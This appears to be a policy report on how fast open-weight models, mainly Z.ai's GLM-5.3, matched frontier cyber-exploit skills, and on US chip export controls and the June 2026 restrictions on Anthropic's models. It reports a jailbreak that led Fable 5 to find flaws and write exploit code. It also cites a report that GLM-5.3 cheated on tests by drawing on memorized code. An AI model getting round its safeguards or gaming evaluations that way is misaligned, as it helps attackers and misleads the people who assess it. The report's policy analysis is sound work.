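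In June, the cheap models were already competitive at finding flaws. Semgrep, a code-security company, tested models on a common flaw in which an application doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see the record they requested. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026). The best Claude model in the test, running inside Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth as much as the frontier models.

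Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, did not think this made GLM-5.2 as capable as Mythos, whose real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. "Nothing open-weight is close to that," he said in July.

### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Dennison's point that month on Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

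ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model gets a description of each flaw and tries to achieve 16 increasingly serious results. The early ones involve crashing the program. Later ones involve reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and the last is *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any code on the target. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the average share of the 16 results it achieves.

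Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the top rung on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. A model could score 31% by climbing five rungs on every flaw, which would let an attacker disturb a browser in 41 ways but not take it over.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Opus 4.6, released only five months before Kimi K3, had averaged step 16 on the same network. Kimi K3 was therefore only months behind, but the gap in steps was large because the frontier had advanced eleven or twelve steps in the meantime, mostly through the jump in April.

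A model this far behind can still do harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who can keep trying has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven runs, and a 90% chance in 22. On a real network, defenders may notice the failed attempts, but the test network was not built to detect them. Repetition also helps much less with a skill the model hardly has, such as taking over V8.

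The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the pattern. If the public versions of American models refuse to write advanced exploits, their answers would contain few good examples for a developer to copy. This explanation is still a guess, and the next Chinese model closed much of the gap within weeks.

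### Did an equal of Mythos Preview arrive?

Counting from April 2026, a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November.

There was good reason to expect open-weight models to take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in frontier cyber skill, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight developers stayed their usual distance behind the trend, they would need those seven months on top of the normal lag, and would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

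Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Z.ai, as reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2%.

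Outside tests support a large gain in GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at this as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). When Anthropic ran ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits, GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

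*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the tests, concludes that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in presenting open-weight rivals as dangerous, but it also conceded that a rival had nearly equalled its own model at the skill that model was famous for. The Japanese result points the same way.

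The skill carries over to real software, at least with expert help. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and the model combined several into an exploit that could read any file on a victim's computer when the victim opened a web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. That took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

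GLM-5.3 does less well at attacks with many stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular ran it on 13 attack scenarios and it completed three at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2% of its runs. GLM-5.3 would have averaged only 23% even if it had completed its three scenarios every time, so it trails Mythos Preview if both models faced the same scenarios. The first closed model Irregular saw make this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

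Irregular also found a problem with tests that use open-source code. It had planted flaws in such code for models to find, and in about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, the model had drawn on a version of the code memorized in training. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't disqualify GLM-5.3. But trailing models have usually been trained on more recent data, which may include discussions of the flaws a benchmark tests for. That would make the lag look shorter, whereas the bias from luck makes it look longer.

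Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, which combines many tests. Its score matches those of closed models six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on the index on 11 November.

The forecast of 4 to 7 months was therefore about right for writing exploits, the skill that caused the alarm. An open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at this a little over four months after Mythos Preview was announced. No model had equalled it on the broader measures by early November, so a government that planned around the forecast would have been somewhat pessimistic about those.

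Z.ai had caught up with the level American models reached in April, but it still trailed the best American models of the autumn. SC Media reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-6 models later solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network.

### Developers outside the United States and China

Much less is known about developers elsewhere. AISI's July study gives no score for Mistral, a French company that also publishes open-weight models. AISI was looking for the open-weight models strongest at cyber tasks, so it presumably did not expect Mistral's to be among them. The fifty top models in the index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski all come from two countries, which also suggests that European models trail, but neither source measures by how many months.

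The Japanese company Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra system performs as well as Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, according to SC Media. The claim covers engineering, science and reasoning, so it doesn't establish how well the system can attack software. Fugu Ultra coordinates several models, so even a strong result wouldn't show that Sakana could train a frontier model of its own. If some of those models came from American companies, the system would depend on continued access to them.

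For a state without a strong developer, the lag of open-weight models matters most, though finding machines and staff will add to the delay. On Epoch's ranking, the best cyber-capable model that the French or Japanese government could have run on its own hardware in November 2026 was Chinese.

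## Whether chip controls lengthen the delay

Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits almost four years after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions may have failed, or Z.ai might have reached that level even sooner without them. Judging which is more likely requires a rough estimate of how many months a chip shortage should delay a developer.

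### Training a model and running it

Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working on one task for weeks or months and constantly exchanging results. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or train for less time, and can test fewer ideas beforehand. Running a copy of the finished model takes only a server or two, and copies looking for flaws in different programs don't need to communicate. The supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a target.

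A state that trains its own model meets the limit on training before the limit on running the model. If it can download the weights instead, only the limit on running the model applies.

That limit is loose. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 at $46. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, a reasonable rate for one like Nvidia's H100, $46 pays for 23 chip-hours. If the hosting company wasn't selling at a loss, 750 such chips could run at least 780 attempts a day. An intelligence service with a list of targets might well run short of staff to read the results before it ran short of chips.

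A chip shortage matters more for larger jobs. OpenAI spent $1.2 million to search Linux once, and a state would need many times that to search all widely used software, or to check all its own software for defence. A shortage therefore slows a country's defenders as well as its attackers.

Chip controls therefore most affect states that train their own models, which in practice means China. They have little direct effect on a state that downloads the models Chinese companies publish. But if the controls slow Chinese developers, states that wait for those models will also get them later.

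### Turning a shortage into months

Suppose a frontier developer trains a model today with an amount of computing C, and a rival state has only C/k. Better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor a each year, so after t years the job takes C/a^t. The state can match today's model when this has fallen to C/k:

C/a^t = C/k, so t = ln k / ln a

The computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls every year, but published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of twenty. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing needed to predict text equally well had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. A later Epoch AI analysis, which combined many benchmarks, put the rate closer to sixfold a year. In late 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimated a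 rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the least computing that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach a given score.

| Yearly efficiency gain, a | Months of delay at k = 5 | At k = 10 | At k = 25 | Months added by each halving of the state's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 25 | 35 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2.0 |

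Halving the state's computing power adds the same number of months to the delay however much it starts with. The added delay is more than half a year at a = 3, a substantial gain from a difficult policy, but two months at a = 60.

The estimates of a disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure of 3 covers only the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include later training, where much recent progress has happened, and part of a small model's score in his data may come from distillation from a larger one. His figures are therefore a better guide to how fast a follower can catch up by any means. But if a government stopped distillation, the value of a would presumably fall, and the same chip shortage would delay the follower longer.

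The formula also assumes that the state's computing stays fixed, that it learns of better methods as soon as anyone does, and that it puts the same share of its computing into one model as the frontier developer did. The first assumption is the least realistic. If the state's computing grows by a factor g each year, the delay becomes ln k / (ln a + ln g). For a state that starts with a tenth of the computing, tripling it each year cuts the delay from 25 months to about 13 at a = 3, and from 10 months to 7 at a = 16. Controls that stop a rival from adding chips can therefore lengthen the delay even when they do not reduce its present stock.

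One can also use the formula to infer computing from the lag. At a = 3, AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag would mean that Chinese developers had about 50% to 70% of the frontier's computing, which hardly anyone believes. At a = 16 they would have about 20% to 40%, and at a = 60 about 10% to 25%. So either efficiency improves much faster than the older estimate suggests, at least for followers, or Chinese developers have more computing than outsiders think.

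### American rules on selling chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, which are powerful but no longer the newest. In a BIS statement (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

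The conditions are fairly strict. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must also screen its own customers to avoid renting the chips to anyone who wouldn't have been allowed to buy them.

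In late February Nvidia reported that it had earned no revenue from the small amounts of H200 chips the US government had approved for Chinese customers, and that it didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Legal H200 sales therefore probably contributed little to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, or to GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model.

If China does buy in volume, a purchase that doubled a developer's usable computing would, by the formula's rough estimate, shorten its delay by two to eight months, depending on a. The cap of one half does not rule out such a doubling, because Chinese developers start with so much less computing than American ones.

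### American rules on renting them

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but there was little need for smuggling if a data centre could keep the chips and sell their computing power to Chinese customers over the network.

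The law seemed to allow Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to export such chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, but BIS had not stated that this covered rented computing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and some companies took this to mean Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could now buy the chips as well.

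BIS rejected that interpretation on 31 May 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the BIS guidance confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody could say how many chips such firms had received in the intervening year. The guidance also let data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

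The next controls covered rented computing. An interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Its reasons for the rule include concerns about weapons development and "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption".

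A significant volume means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek has reported that training its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same training would take about five months on 750 chips. Computing power below the threshold is therefore far too little to train a frontier model of late 2026, but enough to train a smaller one and to run the 780 attack attempts a day worked out above.

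BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS counts the chips at sites that work as one pool together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting them up. The rule also covers a customer from a third country that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't tell the exporter enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

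Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for a user. An online retailer could keep renting chips for that purpose, but someone has to check that it doesn't also use them to train other models.

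The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight notes that exports to the United Arab Emirates are licensed separately, with an exception for approved entities.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it had that power. The House passed the bill in January (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 requirement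 always covered data centres whose main remote customer was Chinese, and invites companies that read it differently to report themselves. A court might take BIS's earlier advice as evidence against that reading.

WilmerHale also sees a split within the government. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

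The trade truce between the United States and China runs out on 10 January 2027. BIS has suspended a separate rule, which would extend its restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates, until the same date. The shared date makes chip controls look partly like a bargaining tool, and either side could still change course. NDTV reports that China might retaliate by limiting mineral exports, while Democrats in the new Congress are expected to push for stricter controls. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the November rule without any amendment. BIS is taking comments until 18 January.

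### How much computing Chinese developers have

Nobody outside China knows this ratio well. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify and China about 15%, which gives a k of 5. But its list covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason to keep quiet about clusters of restricted chips. The ratio also reflects where the machines are rather than who uses them, so a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia would not show up in China's share.

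China makes few AI chips domestically. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Anthropic's policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei's computing output in 2026 is 4% of Nvidia's, so k = 25. If Chinese developers had to rely on this output alone, the formula gives a delay of 14 months at a = 16 and 22 months at a = 6. Anthropic's forecast that tight controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible for those values of a. At a = 60 the delay would be only 9 months.

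This comparison is crude. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so no single American developer gets all its chips, and Chinese firms other than Huawei also make chips. China also still has the chips it has already bought or smuggled.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. Even so, the median is of the same order of magnitude as Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's total production in 2025, and a smuggled Nvidia chip is generally more useful than a Huawei one.

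The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The company also sells computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Because such a company can supply the same customer with similar chips legally or illegally, smuggling and rental are hard to estimate separately.

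Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In a technical report on its V3.2 model in late 2025, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing. Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing, while American rivals could devote a great deal of computing to research for the next generation.

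Developers who want the controls lifted have a reason to blame a chip shortage, which is also a convenient excuse for a weaker model. But DeepSeek's statement concerns a specific weakness in its own product, which is awkward to admit to customers. Lin's point also fits how a shortage affects a company: paying customers and researchers compete for too few chips, and the harm appears later because some experiments were never run.

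### Why a short lag can support opposite policies

The shortage seems real, but the lag is short. If the lag is six months and a is 3, the formula implies that Chinese developers have nearly 60% of the frontier's computing, mostly through purchases, smuggling and rental that the controls failed to stop. Closing those routes enough to cut their computing to 10% of the frontier's would lengthen the lag to 25 months. If a is instead 60, they have about 13% of the frontier's computing, and cutting that to 10% would add less than a month.

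Critics of chip controls often claim both that the controls leak and that they hardly matter, but these are different problems with different remedies. The case for tighter controls is stronger if the leaks are large, because closing them could then lengthen the delay.

Any claim that the controls have worked also depends on a guess about how much computing power China would have had without them. If it would have had half as much as the United States instead of a fifth, the controls would have added about 10 months to the delay at a = 3, 4 months at a = 16 and somewhat under 3 at a = 60. The higher values of a fit the measured lag better, so a gain of three or four months seems more likely than ten. The gain could be close to zero if China has far more chips than the public counts suggest, or if distillation accounts for most of China's progress.

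The timing of past changes is only weak evidence that chip controls lengthen the delay. Chinese subsidiaries could apparently buy chips abroad from May 2025 to May 2026, and AISI's estimate of the lag was two or three months shorter for the open-weight models of 2026 than for those of 2025. Looser controls could explain the shorter lag, but so could better methods or more distillation, and nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries bought.

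The November rule may provide a better test, because it should affect some developers more than others. If computing power abroad matters, companies that rented a lot of it should fall behind Chinese rivals that mostly used chips at home, starting with models trained after February 2027. Everyone in China can read the same papers and download the same open weights, so faster methods would not explain a gap between the two groups. But the comparison could be unreliable if BIS grants licences freely or if companies buy more H200s.

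Records of how much computing each model took to train would be more direct evidence. If GLM-5.3 took about as much as the American models it matches, Z.ai got the chips despite the controls. If it took a tenth as much, better methods or distillation made up the difference. To tell those two apart, a researcher would want to know how well Z.ai's training works without answers from American models, which only Z.ai could easily test. Developers could publish how much computing they used, but a company using restricted chips would have a reason to lie.

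It would also help to watch how developers offer a model to customers after it comes out. A developer short of chips may limit how much customers can use its best model, charge more for it, or release the weights so that others bear the cost of running it. Any of these would suggest that the developer has too few chips to run the model widely, even if it had enough to train it. An intelligence service could still get the chips it needs, since a government can put its own jobs ahead of paying customers.

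### The cost of watching more data centres

Chip controls are easiest to run when few places have advanced chips. Before November, sending these chips to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and BIS has now added five more countries. Many governments want their own data centres, partly because the June directive showed them the risks of depending on American services. Each new centre brings more customers, and someone has to identify who owns them. Some of those customers also resell computing to others.

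BIS puts much of this work on exporters and data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and what they use the computing for, and that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask. A large cloud company can hire people for this, but a new national data centre in a small country may find it cheaper to turn away anyone with Chinese connections, or to avoid American chips once it has a decent alternative. Because Huawei's output is low, most buyers in 2026 are unlikely to have such an alternative soon, but the controls give them a reason to want one.

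The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked ones. A hundred unconnected data centres could therefore rent just under 750 chips each to Chinese companies, almost 75,000 in all, without needing a licence under this part of the rule. Training one model across the sites would require linking them, which would bring them under the rule, but separate copies of a finished model can search for flaws without any link. As data centres multiply, the rule should limit training more effectively than it limits the large-scale use of existing models.

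Host governments can see things that BIS can't, such as which buildings use a lot of power. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Such threats may persuade a government to inspect its data centres, but they can also make it less willing to tell Washington what the inspectors find.

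## Whether model weights and hosted access can be controlled

Chip controls don't keep a rival from getting a model that an American company has already trained. To do that, a government has to stop the weights from leaving or limit who can use the model over a network. The United States has tried each approach once. It dropped its rule on weights before companies had to comply with most of it, and its ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models lasted less than three weeks.

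### The 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its chip controls, also contained the first American export control written for model weights. Officials gave offensive cyber operations as one of their reasons, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. By a standard rule of thumb, that is about 30 times the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS didn't think any existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The developer of a model that reached it would have needed a licence to send the weights to any other country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework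 For AI* (2025) lists 18 destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, for which BIS would normally have granted licences. It would normally have refused them elsewhere.

BIS exempted published weights, along with any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful published one. Restricting a closed model's weights would have achieved little if anyone could download a stronger model. Under this exemption, the control would have loosened automatically as developers used more computing to train open-weight models.

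The control's weakness was that it measured computing instead of skill. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result 16-fold a year, a model as good as one at the threshold would need only about 6 × 10^24 operations a year later, and it could find flaws just as well without needing a licence. The control also did not cover hosted access, so a foreign customer could use a controlled model freely as long as the weights were not transferred.

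None of this was really tested. Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was abandoning the rule. The control on weights remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and BIS removed it in the November 2026 rule on rented computing, as Holland & Knight note.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing.

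On the evening of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without first publishing a rule.

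Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought that restricting them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

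The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. A source told Reuters that more than 100 organisations regained access (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Lutnick could change the list of those exempted at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So for a few days some customers could use Mythos 5, while the other model, which had more safeguards, was still restricted.

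Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations at first, while Anthropic negotiated with the government about its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for official tests. The company had good reasons to settle. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off its products at will.

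### The dispute over what prompted it

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and that Amodei had refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. Anthropic later reported that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and one of its own older models could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

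Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale. But outsiders can repeat a test on other companies' models, and the specialists who signed the open letter of 14 June had reached a similar view. The test can't show whether a better prompt would have got more out of Fable 5. The government's case depends on the claim that one would have, and the government has published no evidence for it.

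According to a single unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

WIRED later identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, as a company that had worried officials. It was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House told Anthropic to cut off the company's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so at once. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom denied having such ties. It is not clear whether SK Telecom was the group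 Albergotti's source had in mind.

If the problem was a jailbreak, the right remedy is a better safeguard. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming work more often. If the problem was an untrustworthy partner, the remedy is to close that partner's account, which Anthropic had already done. Neither problem clearly required cutting off every foreigner's access to Fable 5.

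*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. A government can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, as BIS did when it exempted closed models weaker than published ones. Or it can control any model that has a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. The June order fits the second approach better. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this approach too easily, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

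That argument is a good one for weights but weaker for hosted access, which a company can withdraw within hours, as Anthropic had just demonstrated. The user then keeps only the answers already received. Some of those could be working exploits, so waiting still carries a risk, but a much smaller one than releasing the weights.

### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the agency to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

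Both grounds also require an export, and it isn't obvious what Anthropic exports when someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question. Only the answer reaches Toronto, though export law does cover information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. An answer containing attack code might qualify, but most answers would not. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which kinds of answer were the problem.

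The government could argue that giving foreign customers access to a hosted model is itself an export. BIS took the opposite view of ordinary software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and once took a similar position on rented computing. Commerce might reply that AI models are different because customers can distil them, using their outputs to train another model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the risk of distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's answers, makes hosted access an export. The law does not treat it as an export when a foreigner in the United States receives a program in the form that computers run, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation may well be easier than that, but it takes a very large number of questions. The risk is therefore a reason to limit bulk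 use, but hardly a reason to stop a foreigner from asking a single question.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The remote access bill that the House passed in January could settle part of the question.

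The steps that followed were mostly informal. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer could tell whether its own models had them. The November rule did not specify these features.

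Developers now let the government test new models and suggest who should get them first, having seen a government letter disrupt a competitor's main product on a Friday evening. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controlling how people use a model makes private companies the gatekeepers, since only they can monitor their customers.

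### Theft of weights

In 2024 the American research institute RAND described five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
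| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A defender may have to spend far more than an attacker's budget, because there are so many ways to attack a developer. RAND counted 38, from exploiting a software flaw to bribing an employee. It recommended keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems and giving as few people as possible access to the weights. It did not think any company could yet reach level 5, and expected this to require help from national-security agencies.

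Capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights is a useful protection at the middle levels. If the file is one terabyte and the cap is one megabyte a second, a full copy takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap does not protect against someone with the authority to raise it.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not designed to stop states that targeted the company with novel methods or recruited insiders. Its security may have improved since, but the results on the Zero Energy test network showed that attackers' tools have improved too. Frontier developers have security staff, which that network lacked, but they also face much more determined attackers.

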